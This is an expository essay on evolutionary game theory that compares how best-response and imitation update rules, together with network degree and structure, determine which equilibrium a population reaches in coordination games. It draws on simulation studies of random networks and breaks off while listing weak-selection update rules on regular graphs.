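# Imitation, best response and the effect of neighbourhood structure on which equilibrium a population reaches

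## Games on networks, rules for changing strategy, and the choice between equilibria

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population whose members repeatedly play the same game and revise their strategies based on the results. Biologists first used it to describe natural selection, with payoff representing reproductive success, and social scientists later applied it to people who learn from experience. In the network version, each player occupies a node of a graph and plays only against its neighbours, the players it is linked to. A player's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. When every player is linked to every other, the graph is complete and the population is well-mixed.

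Many games have more than one equilibrium, meaning a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives the example of choosing a text-editing program. People who work together do best if they all use the same one, and what their colleagues use matters more to them than what most other people use. Classical game theory cannot predict which program people will adopt. Each shared standard is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who switches alone does worse, and no refinement of the equilibrium concept can rule out a strict equilibrium. The problem of equilibrium selection is to determine which equilibrium a population ends up playing.

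Predicting which equilibrium a population will reach requires an update rule, the procedure by which a player decides whether to keep or change strategy. Under best-response rules, players choose the best reply to what their neighbours are doing, while under imitation rules they copy neighbours who are doing well. How much the network's structure affects the final equilibrium depends heavily on the type of rule.

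### The game

Each player has two strategies, A and B. The entries are the payoffs to the player choosing the row.

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | S |
| **B** | T | 0 |

*Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* (Raducha and San Miguel, 2022) shows that two parameters are enough to describe the whole family of games. A general game of this type has four payoffs: R when both players choose A, P when both choose B, and, when they differ, S for the A-player and T for the B-player. A is the strategy that gives the higher payoff when both players use it, so R is larger than P. Subtracting P from all four payoffs and dividing by R − P turns R into 1 and P into 0, leaving two parameters, which are still called S and T. Neither step changes the order of the payoffs.

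The two-number form is fully general only where every player has the same degree, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) point out in *Evolutionary game theory*. A player's income is normally the sum of its payoffs over all neighbours, so adding 1 to every entry in the payoff matrix gives an extra 10 to a player with ten neighbours but only 2 to a player with two. The addition cancels when a best-responder compares two strategies against the same neighbours, but not when an imitator compares players with different degrees.

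Against a B-player, A earns S and B earns 0, so A is the better reply when S is positive. Against an A-player, B earns T and A earns 1, so B is the better reply when T exceeds 1. The four combinations of these conditions give four different games. The last column of the table shows where a large well-mixed population ends up under the replicator equation, the standard model in which a strategy grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population average.

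| Game | S | T | Better reply to A | Better reply to B | Well-mixed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | above 0 | below 1 | A | A | all A |
| Snowdrift | above 0 | above 1 | B | A | a mix, with a share S/(S + T − 1) of A |
| Prisoner's dilemma | below 0 | above 1 | B | B | all B |
| Coordination | below 0 | below 1 | A | B | all A or all B, depending on the start |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A stands for cooperating and B for defecting. Both players do better if they both choose A than if they both choose B, but B gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does. The snowdrift game is named after two people stuck on either side of a snowdrift that blocks a road. Each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. In the harmony game, A is better whatever the other player does, so no conflict arises.

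Only the coordination game has two equilibria in which everyone does the same thing, so the question of equilibrium selection arises only there. The best-known coordination game is the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. By convention, a stag hunt has T between 0 and 1 and S between −1 and 0. Coordination games also include those with negative T, where a B-player earns less against an A-player than against another B-player.

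The running example is one such game, with S = −3 and T = −1. Before normalisation, two players who both play A get 2 each, and two who both play B get 1 each. If one plays A and the other B, the A-player loses 2 and the B-player gets 0. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the normalised form.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives everyone a higher payoff than the other equilibrium. Here that is always all-A, which gives each player 1 per interaction, while all-B gives 0. A strategy is risk-dominant, as John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined the term, if it has the higher expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. That expected payoff is (1 + S)/2 for A and T/2 for B, so A is risk-dominant when T < S + 1, B is when T > S + 1, and neither is when T = S + 1.

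Below the line, A is the safer strategy and also gives the higher payoff when everyone uses it. Above the line, A still gives the higher payoff when everyone uses it, but B is safer. The running example lies above the line because T is −1 and S + 1 is −2. Against an opponent who chooses A or B with equal probability, A's average payoff is −1 and B's is −0.5.

Roca and colleagues call hare the risk-dominant choice in a stag hunt with payoffs of 6 for hunting stag together, 1 for hunting stag alone, 5 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and 2 for both hunting hare. Their reason is that hare is better when the other player also picks hare. This condition is weaker than risk dominance, because in every coordination game each strategy is the best reply to itself. By Harsanyi and Selten's test, which here compares average payoffs against an opponent equally likely to choose either strategy,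 stag and hare tie at 3.5. Normalised, the game has S = −1/4 and T = 3/4, which puts it exactly on the line where neither strategy is risk-dominant.

The same comparison works for any mixture of opponents. If a share x of them play A, then A earns x + (1 − x)S per encounter and B earns xT. A is the better choice when x exceeds

x* = −S / (1 − S − T).

Which equilibrium is risk dominant depends on whether x* is above or below one half. In the running example x* is 3/5, so a player does better with A only if more than 60 per cent of their opponents play it.

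### Three rules for changing strategy

*Equilibration of Coordinating Imitation and Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) illustrates the two kinds of rule with people choosing between two communication platforms. Some choose based on how many of their friends are on each platform (best response), and others based on how satisfied their friends are (imitation).

Under myopic best response, or best response for short, a player adopts the strategy that would earn more against its neighbours' current strategies. If m of its k neighbours play A, then A would earn m + (k − m)S and B would earn mT. In a coordination game, the player therefore chooses A when m/k is above x*. The rule is "myopic" because the player ignores how its neighbours may react later. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) calls best response introspective, in contrast to social learning, and treats it as the error-free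 extreme of a family of rules in which more rational players choose the better strategy more often.

Under imitate-the-best, which some papers call unconditional imitation, a player compares the total each neighbour earned from all of that neighbour's games. If the highest earner did better than the player, the player copies that neighbour's strategy. Otherwise, it keeps its own. The rule is deterministic except when there are ties.

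Under proportional imitation, also called the replicator rule, players switch more cautiously. The player picks one neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's strategy only if the neighbour earned more, with probability equal to the difference in income divided by φ, the largest difference that the game and the network allow. With degree 4 in the running example, incomes range from −12 (an A-player among four B-players) to 4 (an A-player among four A-players), so φ is 16. If the neighbour earned 2 more, the player copies with probability 1/8.

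Proportional imitation has a theoretical justification that imitate-the-best lacks. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) studied people who repeatedly choose among actions with uncertain payoffs and see one other person's action and payoff between choices. He looked for rules that never lower expected payoffs, whatever the payoff distributions. The best of these rules is a form of proportional imitation, and in a large population its aggregate effect approximates the replicator equation. Copying anyone who did better, by however little, can lower expected payoffs under some distributions.

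Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 6 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.6. People who take the safe action and observe a gambler see a higher payoff 60 per cent of the time. Gamblers who observe someone taking the safe action see a higher payoff only 40 per cent of the time. If everyone copies whichever action did better, the population drifts towards the gamble, even though its average payoff is lower. Weighting each switch by the size of the payoff difference gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 towards the gamble and 0.4 × 5 = 2 towards the safe action. The population then moves towards the safe action, with a net weight of 1.4, which equals the difference between the two average payoffs.

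Schlag's result, however, assumes that an action has the same payoff distribution for everybody. On a network, the payoff from playing A depends on the player's position, so a neighbour's success with a strategy may be a poor guide to what that strategy would earn at one's own node.

The rules also require players to know different things. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, note that a best-responder must know all the available strategies and how its co-players' strategies are distributed. It must also know the payoffs well enough to calculate an income it has never received, but it doesn't need to know what anyone else earns. An imitator needs to know others' incomes but not the payoff table. Weidenholzer argues that the imitator's situation is often more realistic, since people may not know the available strategies, or even that they are in a game, but have a fair idea of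 how well their neighbours are doing. Imitate-the-best requires the incomes of the whole neighbourhood, while proportional imitation requires one neighbour's income and a sense of how large income differences can be.

Imitation and best response also differ in whether they can bring back a strategy that has died out. Imitators can only copy what somebody is playing, so imitation alone cannot change a population in which everyone plays the same strategy. Szabó and Fáth call such rules non-innovative. Best response is innovative, because a player can adopt a strategy that nobody currently uses. A player surrounded by B-players has reason to try A only if S is above 0, and a player surrounded by A-players has reason to try B only if T is above 1. A coordination game is one in which neither condition holds. The ability to revive extinct strategies therefore matters in the prisoner's dilemma,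 snowdrift and harmony games. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) observes that best-responders in the prisoner's dilemma all end up defecting. In a coordination game, both uniform states persist under either kind of rule unless players make mistakes. Many economic models therefore add rare mistakes to find out which equilibrium is harder to upset.

### Neighbours and neighbours' neighbours

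For coordination, the most important difference between best response and imitation is how much of the network affects a single decision. A player using best response considers only the strategies of its neighbours. An imitator considers its neighbours' incomes, which depend on the strategies of their own neighbours. The decision to imitate therefore also depends on players two links away, although the imitator never plays against them and need not know who they are.

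In the running example, S = −3 and T = −1. On a network where everyone has four neighbours, a B-player with two A-neighbours and two B-neighbours earns −1 from each A-neighbour and 0 from each B-neighbour, for a total of −2. If it played A instead, it would earn 1 + 1 − 3 − 3 = −4. A best-responder therefore keeps B, regardless of what players other than its neighbours do.

Here are two ways to fill in the second ring. In the first, one A-neighbour has three A-neighbours and the B-player in question as its fourth neighbour, while the other A-neighbour has two A-neighbours. In the second, both A-neighbours have only two A-neighbours. In both cases, each B-neighbour has exactly one A-neighbour.

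| | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the B-player | −2 | −2 |
| Income of the better-placed A-neighbour | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Income of each B-neighbour | −1 | −1 |
| Best response | keeps B | keeps B |
| Imitate-the-best | switches to A | keeps B |
| Proportional imitation | switches to A with probability 1/32 | keeps B |

In the first arrangement, the highest earner the player can see is an A-player with a payoff of 0, so a player who imitates the best switches to A. In the second, the highest earners are the B-neighbours, so the player keeps B. The player's own strategy and each neighbour's strategy do not differ between the two arrangements. Under proportional imitation, the probability of 1/32 is the 1/4 chance of looking at the successful A-neighbour multiplied by the 1/8 chance of copying a neighbour who earns 2 more.

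The switch is a mistake by a best-responder's standard, since it lowers the player's income from −2 to −4. The player copied a strategy that was working well for a neighbour in different surroundings. But the switch also raises that neighbour's income from 0 to 4, since it now has four A-neighbours, and lowers the income of each of the two B-neighbours from −1 to −2, since each now has one more A-neighbour. If the player revises again, the best earner it can see is still an A-player, by a wider margin, so it stays with A even though it would earn more by returning to B. A best-responder would switch back immediately. A tight group of A-players can therefore recruit imitators at its edge who would still earn more by playing B, and these recruits raise the incomes that attract the next ones.

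An extra A-player in the second ring, two steps from an imitator, can also keep the imitator at B. When T is positive, as in the stag hunt, a B-player gains from each A-neighbour, so the extra A-player may raise the income of a B-neighbour that the imitator then copies. Extra A-players never have this effect under best response in a coordination game, because a player that prefers A with a given number of A-neighbours also prefers it with more.

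The number of players in the second ring depends on the network. With degree k there can be up to k(k − 1) of them, which is 12 for degree 4, but there are fewer when neighbours share neighbours. On a square grid where each player interacts with the eight surrounding cells, this overlap reduces the number from a possible 56 to 16. Traulsen and Claussen (2004), in *Similarity based cooperation and spatial segregation*, describe players who copy the most successful neighbour on such a grid. A player's new strategy depends on a five-by-five block of cells, because the incomes of everyone in the inner three-by-three block are involved. A best-responder would need only the inner block. Two networks with the same degree can therefore differ in who is linked to whom one step further out, which can greatly affect an imitator's next decision but not a best-responder's.

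### Why the rules nearly agree on a complete graph

On a complete graph, everyone is everyone's neighbour, so there is no second ring. All A-players have the same income, as do all B-players. Copying the most successful neighbour therefore means copying the strategy that currently earns more, which is close to what a best-responder does.

Sandholm (1998), in *Simple and Clever Decision Rules for a Model of Evolution*, explains why the agreement is not quite exact. If n of the N players use A, each A-player meets n − 1 other A-players and earns (n − 1) + (N − n)S in total, while each B-player earns nT. An imitating B-player compares these two totals. A best-responding B-player takes into account that switching would add one to the number of A-players, so it compares nT with what it would earn after switching, n + (N − n − 1)S. Sandholm calls the imitative comparison "simple" and the best-response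 comparison "clever".

In a large population, one player's switch hardly matters. In the running example with 1,000 players, both rules lead everyone to choose B when there are 599 or fewer A-players, and A when there are 601 or more. The rules differ only when there are exactly 600 A-players, and then only for B-players. An imitator sees A-players earning −601 and B-players earning −600, so it stays with B. A best-responder calculates that it would earn −597 as an A-player, so it switches.

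In a very small population the discrepancy can be serious. In a two-player harmony game with S = 0.2 and T = 0.8, A is the better strategy whichever strategy the opponent plays. But if one player plays A and the other B, the B-player earns 0.8 and the A-player 0.2, so an imitating A-player switches to B. Both then earn 0, and neither has an A-player to copy. Sandholm's paper responds to anomalies of this kind in an influential 1993 model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, whose players had usually been regarded as best-responders although they in effect followed the simple rule.

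Proportional imitation falls into line as well. In a large well-mixed population the share x of A-players follows the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[x + (1 − x)S − xT].

The expression in square brackets is A's average payoff minus B's, and it changes sign at the same threshold x* as in best response. Under all three rules, a large well-mixed population moves towards all-A if it starts above x* and towards all-B if it starts below. Starting from an even split, it reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium, because x* is below one half exactly when A is risk-dominant. In the running example, the threshold is 60 per cent, so an even split leads to all-B.

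Local effects are changes in the outcome, relative to a well-mixed population, that come from who is linked to whom. Roca and colleagues conclude that the choice of update rule may make little difference on a complete network but becomes crucial once the population has structure. Raducha and San Miguel, reviewing earlier work on coordination, find signs that local effects are stronger under imitative rules.

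The second-ring mechanism makes that pattern plausible, but it describes one decision by one player, and an equilibrium results from thousands of decisions. Players using proportional imitation are also influenced by the second ring, but they respond slowly and at random, so local advantages may disappear before they spread. Best-responders ignore the second ring at each step, but their neighbours have been responding to their own neighbours, so the network's structure could still affect the outcome over many rounds. Tests on a range of networks and rules are needed to establish whether neighbourhood structure changes which equilibrium imitators reach, and whether it really has no effect on which one best-responders reach.

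## Random networks: three update rules compared in coordination games

Raducha and San Miguel compared the three rules most directly, running best response, proportional imitation and imitate-the-best on the same random networks, in the same coordination games and from the same kind of starting state. In the abstract of their 2021 preprint, they call local effects "significantly more important" for imitate-the-best than for the other two rules.

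### How the simulations worked

The study used two kinds of random network. In a random regular graph, every player has exactly k neighbours, chosen at random. In an Erdős–Rényi network, each pair of players has the same probability of being neighbours, so the number of neighbours varies around an average. Both kinds have little clustering, meaning that a player's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other. With 1,000 players who each have 8 neighbours, two neighbours of the same player are linked less than 1 per cent of the time. A player's second ring, the neighbours of its neighbours, therefore contains nearly all of the 56 players it could.

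At the start of each run, every player received A or B with equal probability. Everyone then played one round, so that imitators had incomes to compare. Raducha and San Miguel warn that starting from a fixed income, such as zero, can lead to considerably different results. The program then repeatedly picked one player at random, who played the game with all its neighbours and then applied its update rule. Nobody made mistakes, and a run normally ended when no player would change strategy any more.

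Updating one player at a time avoids a cycle that can occur when everyone revises at once. If two players have only each other as neighbours and play different strategies, simultaneous best responses make them swap strategies forever, whereas if only one of them revises, they end up playing the same strategy.

### When both equilibria are equally good

The first test was the pure coordination game, in which two players each get 1 if they both play A or both play B, and 0 otherwise. This game lies outside the normalised family, where B-B has a payoff of 0. Neither strategy is payoff-dominant or risk-dominant, so the only question is whether the population coordinates on one of them. A player's total payoff is the number of neighbours who play the same strategy, so best response means following the majority of one's neighbours.

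Raducha and San Miguel ran this game 500 times at each degree with 1,000 players. Under both proportional imitation and best response, populations on networks of degree 3 or less stopped with roughly half the players on each strategy, and full agreement first appeared at degree 4. From degree 5 upwards, proportional imitation always led to full agreement. Under best response, some runs still ended in disagreement at degrees 5, 7, 9 and 11, but none did at the even degrees in between.

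Imitate-the-best needed many more links. Up to degree 8, the final split stayed centred on half and half. At degree 9, some runs began to end with about 20 or 80 per cent of players on A, and the first runs with complete agreement appeared at about degree 15. Even at degree 60, a run could still end without complete agreement. Results on Erdős–Rényi networks were similar, except that the change under imitate-the-best started at an average degree of 6 and best response showed no difference between odd and even degrees. *Network coevolution drives segregation and enhances Pareto optimal equilibrium selection* (González Casado, Sánchez and San Miguel, 2022) repeated the simulations for the two imitation rules on Erdős–Rényi networks. Its supplement reports that 79 per cent of imitate-the-best runs reached full agreement at an average degree of 30.

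### Why play freezes

Disconnected networks explain the failures only at the lowest degrees. At degree 1 the network is a set of separate pairs. Best response makes every pair match, but under either imitation rule a mismatched pair stays mismatched, because both players earn 0 and neither has a better earner to copy. At degree 2 the network consists of one or a few long loops. Populations still freeze from degree 3 upwards, where a random regular graph is a single well-connected piece.

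Under best response at degree 3, players on a closed loop of A-players never switch, whatever happens elsewhere, because each has two A-neighbours out of three. The same holds for a loop of B-players. *Majority dynamics on trees and the dynamic cavity method* (2009) cites a proof by Howard that endless chains of both kinds almost surely form on infinite trees of degree 3. Large random regular graphs of that degree look locally like these trees. At degree 4, a player on such a loop has only two neighbours out of four playing its own strategy, so the loop can dissolve if ties are broken at random. At degree 5, a stable group must be denser, since each member needs three neighbours inside it. The paper attributes the difference between odd and even degrees in majority-following to ties, which can occur only when the degree is even.

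Imitate-the-best has a different and more robust trap. Suppose a player and all k of its neighbours play A. The central player earns the maximum payoff, k. Its neighbours see this payoff, and any B-player they see earns less because it has at least one A-neighbour. All k + 1 players therefore keep playing A forever. At degree 8, one of the outer players in this group may have one A-neighbour and seven B-neighbours. It earns 1 and would earn 7 by switching, but it keeps copying the central player. A best-responder would switch at once. A proportional imitator would probably switch soon, because it looks at one random neighbour at a time and would come across a B-player earning more than 1.

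González Casado and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain the sizes of surviving minorities in their simulations. With an average degree of 30, the smallest self-sustaining group should have 31 members. The groups they found had about 50, because the rim players usually keep some of their other neighbours in the group too.

A rough count of these groups also explains the threshold of 9. In a random start, the chance that a given player and all its k neighbours play A is (1/2)^(k + 1). With 1,000 players, the expected number of all-A groups is about 31 at degree 4, about 1 at degree 9 and about 0.015 at degree 15. The expected numbers of all-B groups are the same. If both kinds are present at the start, full agreement is impossible. At higher degrees, the runs that freeze must freeze around groups that form during play.

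Doubling the population doubles the expected number of groups, and one extra neighbour per player halves it, so the threshold degree should rise with the logarithm of population size. Raducha and San Miguel varied the population from 500 to 16,000, and a logarithmic curve fitted their thresholds best. A power law, with the threshold proportional to N to the power 0.1, fitted nearly as well. Under the power law, a population a thousand times larger needs about twice the degree. On either curve, the threshold rises without limit but shrinks towards zero as a fraction of the population, so agreement never requires anything close to a complete graph.

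### Does population size matter under best response?

For best response and proportional imitation, Raducha and San Miguel found the same results with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 players, and they conclude that even very large populations reach agreement when the degree is 4 or more. Results from physics are a reason for caution about this conclusion for best response. In the Ising model of magnetism at zero temperature, each site aligns with the majority of its neighbours, which is best response in the pure coordination game except for the treatment of ties. Castellano, Loreto and colleagues simulated this process on Erdős–Rényi networks in *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks*. On sparse networks, some runs ended with two intertwined groups of about equal size, and this outcome tended to become more likely as the population grew. It occurred about as often in repeated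 runs on a single network as in runs on fresh networks, so a few unusual networks do not explain it.

In their simulations, Raducha and San Miguel also saw some best-response runs on Erdős–Rényi networks stop near an even split, up to an average degree of 9. The two studies reach different conclusions about what happens to those runs as the population grows, and a range of 1,000 to 4,000 players is too narrow to settle the question.

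Castellano and colleagues cite a theorem by Häggström that this process never reaches complete order on a random graph in the limit of infinite size, whatever the average degree. But the theorem's lower bound on the share of mismatched links is about 10⁻²⁰ at an average degree of 7, far too small to notice in any real population. *Convergence, unanimity and disagreement in majority dynamics on unimodular graphs* (2014) contains a theorem showing disagreement on random graphs of degree 4, where the simulations show agreement. The theorem and the simulations may both be right, because players in that model revise simultaneously and the outcome at degree 4 depends heavily on how they treat ties.

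Agreement is easier to prove on dense networks. According to *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs* (2026), Tran and Vu showed that the initial majority wins if half its lead, multiplied by the link probability, is at least 10, given some further conditions. A random start with 1,000 players typically gives one side a lead of about 32, so the condition requires an average degree of about 630. The 2026 paper analyses leads of this size on much sparser networks, whose average degree grows as a fixed power of the population. The simulations are a harder case because they hold degree constant while the population grows.

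### When one equilibrium is better and the other safer

The second set of simulations used normalised coordination games, in which everyone gets a higher payoff when all play A than when all play B, but B is risk-dominant whenever T is greater than S + 1. Raducha and San Miguel mapped the final state across values of S and T. They used 1,000 players for degrees 8, 32, 128 and 999 (the complete graph), and also ran degree 8 with 10,000 players.

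Under best response and proportional imitation, populations reached all-A where T was below S + 1 and all-B where it was above, at every degree. Under imitate-the-best, the boundary between the two outcomes was at T = S + 1 only on the complete graph. On sparser networks it moved into the region where B is risk-dominant, so populations reached all-A in some games where B was the safer choice.

A mean-field calculation, which replaces each player's actual neighbourhood with an average one, gives the best-response result. If a share x of the population plays A, the calculation assumes that kx of each player's k neighbours play A and k(1 − x) play B.

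Each strategy's income is then k times its average payoff per encounter in a well-mixed population. The degree drops out of the comparison, and A is the better reply when x exceeds the same threshold x*. Above this threshold every B-player who revises switches to A, and those players make up a share 1 − x of the population. Below it every A-player who revises switches to B, and their share is x. Both cases fit into one equation,

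dx/dt = c[θ(x − x*) − x],

where θ equals 1 if the expression in its brackets is positive and 0 otherwise, and c sets the speed. Starting from an even split, the population therefore reaches the risk-dominant equilibrium, just as the replicator equation predicts for proportional imitation.

The share of A-players varies between neighbourhoods, especially small ones. In the running example (S = −3, T = −1) x* is 3/5, so a best-responder with eight neighbours needs at least five A-neighbours to prefer A. At a random start 36 per cent of players have that many, compared with none in the mean-field calculation. The share of players who prefer A is about 11 per cent at degree 32 and about 1 per cent at degree 128. All three figures are below one half, so the share of A falls from the first revisions onwards, and degree affects only how fast it falls.

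One exception does not show clearly at the degrees in the study's maps. For any x* between 4/9 and 5/9, a player with nine neighbours follows the majority, choosing A with five or more A-neighbours and B with four or fewer. With T = −1, this covers every S between −2.5 and −1.6. Best-responders of degree 9 play all these games as if the two equilibria were equally good, and from an even split they should end up at either one with equal probability. At small odd degrees, the sharp change at T = S + 1 therefore becomes a band in which risk dominance has no influence. The band narrows quickly as degree rises and does not exist at even degrees.

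### The running example as degree rises

Raducha and San Miguel tested how degree changes the outcome under imitate-the-best. They fixed the payoffs at S = −3 and T = −1 and ran the game 100 times at each degree with 1,000 players.

| Degree | Final state under imitate-the-best |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | frozen mixture of A and B |
| 4 to about 20 | all-A in every run |
| about 20 to about 55 | all-A in some runs; in others all-B, or a frozen mixture with at most half the players on A |
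| about 55 to about 100 | all-B or a frozen mixture |
| about 100 and above | all-B in every run |

In this game, best response and proportional imitation lead to all-B whenever the population coordinates, except at the small odd degrees just described. So from degree 4 to about 20, changing only the update rule can change which equilibrium the same population reaches from the same start.

The range of degrees that produces all-A shrinks as A becomes riskier. At S = −4 and below, all-A never appeared, and populations went straight from frozen mixtures to all-B as degree rose. With T still at −1, the value of S at which the outcome changes was roughly proportional to k to the power −0.17 up to about degree 250, so each doubling of the degree brought it about 11 per cent closer to zero. It reached −2, where risk dominance changes, only on the complete graph. Raducha and San Miguel call the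 payoff-dominant equilibrium fragile because it is reached only when A is not too risky and the network is neither very sparse nor very dense.

### Why the average misleads when players copy the best

The mean-field argument treats all A-players as having the same income, which is nearly true on a dense network. On a sparse network, some A-players happen to have mostly A-neighbours and earn far more than average, and imitators copy these players.

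A rough calculation for the running example shows how much this matters. At a random start, a player has k/2 A-neighbours on average, with a standard deviation of √k/2. Replacing one B-neighbour with an A-neighbour raises an A-player's income by 4 and lowers a B-player's by 1. A-players' incomes therefore average −k with a standard deviation of 2√k, and B-players' incomes average −k/2 with a standard deviation of √k/2. The last two columns of the table give the estimated highest income among a player's k/2 A-neighbours and among its k/2 B-neighbours, assuming normally distributed incomes.

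| Degree | Average A-player | Average B-player | Best A-neighbour | Best B-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −5 | −2.6 | −3.2 |
| 20 | −20 | −10 | −6.2 | −6.6 |
| 30 | −30 | −15 | −11.0 | −10.3 |
| 100 | −100 | −50 | −55.0 | −38.8 |

The average B-player earns more than the average A-player at every degree k, and the gap grows in proportion to k. The advantage of the luckiest A-players grows only slightly faster than √k, so it can outweigh B's lead only while k is small. The best A-neighbour earns more than the best B-neighbour up to a degree in the low twenties, close to where the simulations no longer always reach all-A. With S = −4, the same calculation puts the best B-neighbour ahead at every degree, which fits the absence of all-A outcomes in those simulations. The match is surprisingly close for such a crude calculation, which covers only the first revisions.

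González Casado and colleagues give the same explanation without the arithmetic. Near the line where risk dominance changes, A-players gain enough from a few links with each other to offset their losses against B-players. Copying the best neighbour then favours any A-player with slightly more A-neighbours than usual.

The self-sustaining groups from the pure coordination game add to A's advantage. An A-player whose neighbours all play A still earns k, which no B-player can match, so an all-A group is permanent under imitate-the-best in any coordination game. A B-player whose neighbours all play B earns 0, so its neighbours will instead copy any A-player they can see with a positive payoff. On a sparse network, where random starts usually contain some all-A groups, a population of these imitators cannot reach all-B. Whether it reaches all-A depends on whether the groups can grow, and at S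 = −4 the players at their edges lose too much for the groups to do so.

### Proportional imitation behaves like best response

These results support a claim about imitate-the-best and best response, but not the wider claim that imitation in general is sensitive to network structure. Proportional imitators also compare incomes that depend on their neighbours' neighbours, yet at every degree tested their populations changed equilibrium at the same line as populations of best-responders. Raducha and San Miguel describe proportional imitation as the rule least affected by local effects. Its populations also took a similar time to settle at all degrees except the lowest, whereas under best response the slowdown near T = S + 1 was sharp at degree 8 and had vanished by degree 128.

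Part of the reason is how strongly players respond to a difference in income. On any link between an A-player and a B-player, the lower earner may copy the higher earner's action, with a probability proportional to the difference. The net effect over all such links therefore depends on the average difference in income, as in Schlag's comparison of a gamble with a safe action. An exceptionally successful A-player persuades the neighbours who happen to look at it, but an equally large number of ordinary comparisons go the other way. At a random start in the running example, the average difference favours B at every degree. Models of weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly influence copying, give a more general version of this result.

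So the second ring matters more because of the weight the update rule gives to its extreme incomes than because players can see it. Under imitate-the-best, a player responds only to the highest income in view, however unusual it is.

All these networks are random, so the insensitivity of best response may not extend to other networks. In simulations reported in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010) found that clustering, and especially communities, helped populations reach efficient outcomes. Raducha and San Miguel cite that study as evidence that clustering can affect equilibrium selection under best response too, at least when players make mistakes. The effect of degree on imitators does not carry over to every network either, since on sparse rings more neighbours help those who copy the best to reach all-A.

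### Two games at once

In a follow-up, *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks*, Raducha and San Miguel (2022) placed players on two networks, or layers, with a different coordination game on each. Strategy A was risk-dominant on the first layer and strategy B on the second, by equal margins. A fraction q of the players belonged to both layers and had to use the same strategy on each. When q was 0, each layer reached its own risk-dominant equilibrium. When q was large enough, the two layers had to settle on the same strategy, and because the design was symmetric, there was no obvious reason for one strategy to win more often.

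Under best response, once the layers agreed, they were equally likely to agree on A or B. Under both imitation rules, they agreed only on A over a range of q, which for proportional imitation lay at intermediate values. With every player on both layers, A still won more often under proportional imitation, taking 60 to 80 per cent of runs in one family of games and nearly all runs in the stag hunt family. Here the results for proportional imitation are closer to those for imitate-the-best than to those for best response.

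The experiment does not isolate the effect of neighbourhoods, however. It tested proportional imitation and best response mainly on networks of degree 8, but imitate-the-best only on complete graphs, because only there does that rule's outcome change at T = S + 1. A preference for A on a complete graph cannot come from who is linked to whom within a layer. It may come partly from how the program handled players who belonged to both layers. When such a player revised on one layer, the program copied its latest income to the other layer along with its strategy. B-players on the second layer could thus see an income of 8 for a player surrounded by A on the first, while a player surrounded by B on the second earned 0. That difference in income would influence imitators but not best-responders.

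The best-response results also confirm that outcomes under this rule change in steps as the payoffs vary. In one family of games, widening the gap between the layers' values of S from 0.4 to 0.8 did not change the outcome, and neither did widening it from 1.2 to 1.6. The threshold x* on the first layer is 0.45 at a gap of 0.4 and 0.40 at a gap of 0.8, and a player with eight neighbours needs four A-neighbours to exceed either. At gaps of 1.2 and 1.6, the thresholds are 0.35 and 0.30, and three A-neighbours are enough to exceed both.

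### Players who can change their neighbours

González Casado and colleagues let the network change. When two neighbours played different strategies, one of them cut the link with probability p and formed a new one with a randomly chosen player. The networks had 1,000 players and an average degree of 30. Without rewiring, the simulations reproduced the earlier results, with proportional imitation following the line T = S + 1 and imitate-the-best reaching all-A some way beyond it.

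With rewiring, proportional imitators could also coordinate on A where B is risk-dominant. At S = −1.35 and T = 0, where B is risk-dominant by a small margin, the population reached all-B at low p and all-A at higher p. At still higher p, it split into two separate networks, one playing A and the other B. González Casado and colleagues suggest that rewiring lets A-players find each other before they copy neighbours who are doing better with B. Once connected, A-players earn more than any group of B-players.

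Further from the line, at S = −2.5 and T = −0.5, the whole population never settled on A. It went to all-B at low and medium p and split in two at high p, with A surviving in the smaller part. With T fixed at 0.5, the amount of rewiring needed for all-A rose as S fell from −0.5 towards −1.5, and below −1.5 the network broke apart before the population reached all-A. Under imitate-the-best, rewiring only widened a region of all-A that already existed on fixed networks.

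## Regular graphs under weak selection: how far each copying rule responds to structure

In the simulations on random networks, degree had a large effect on players who copied their best neighbour and almost none on players using proportional imitation. Mathematical models of copying on regular graphs, where every player has the same degree k, help explain the difference. These models give short formulas but assume weak selection, meaning payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom.

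### Weak selection and four copying rules

The models convert a player's income into a fitness, equal to 1 − w + w × income, where w is the intensity of selection. Fitness equals income when w is 1 and does not depend on income when w is 0. Weak selection is the limit in which w approaches 0. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, justify an adjustable w by arguing that fitness usually depends on many things besides one game. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, add that weak selection makes the equations approximately linear and therefore solvable.

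Ohtsuki and Nowak analyse four update rules:

- Death-birth: a random player dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the vacancy, with chances proportional to their fitness. In terms of learning, a random player drops its strategy and copies a neighbour, favouring the fitter ones.
- Imitation: as under death-birth, except that the player counts itself among the candidates, so it may keep its strategy.
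- Pairwise comparison: a random player looks at one random neighbour and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wΔ)), where Δ is how much more the neighbour earns. If the two earn the same, the probability is one half.
- Birth-death: a player reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness relative to the whole population, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

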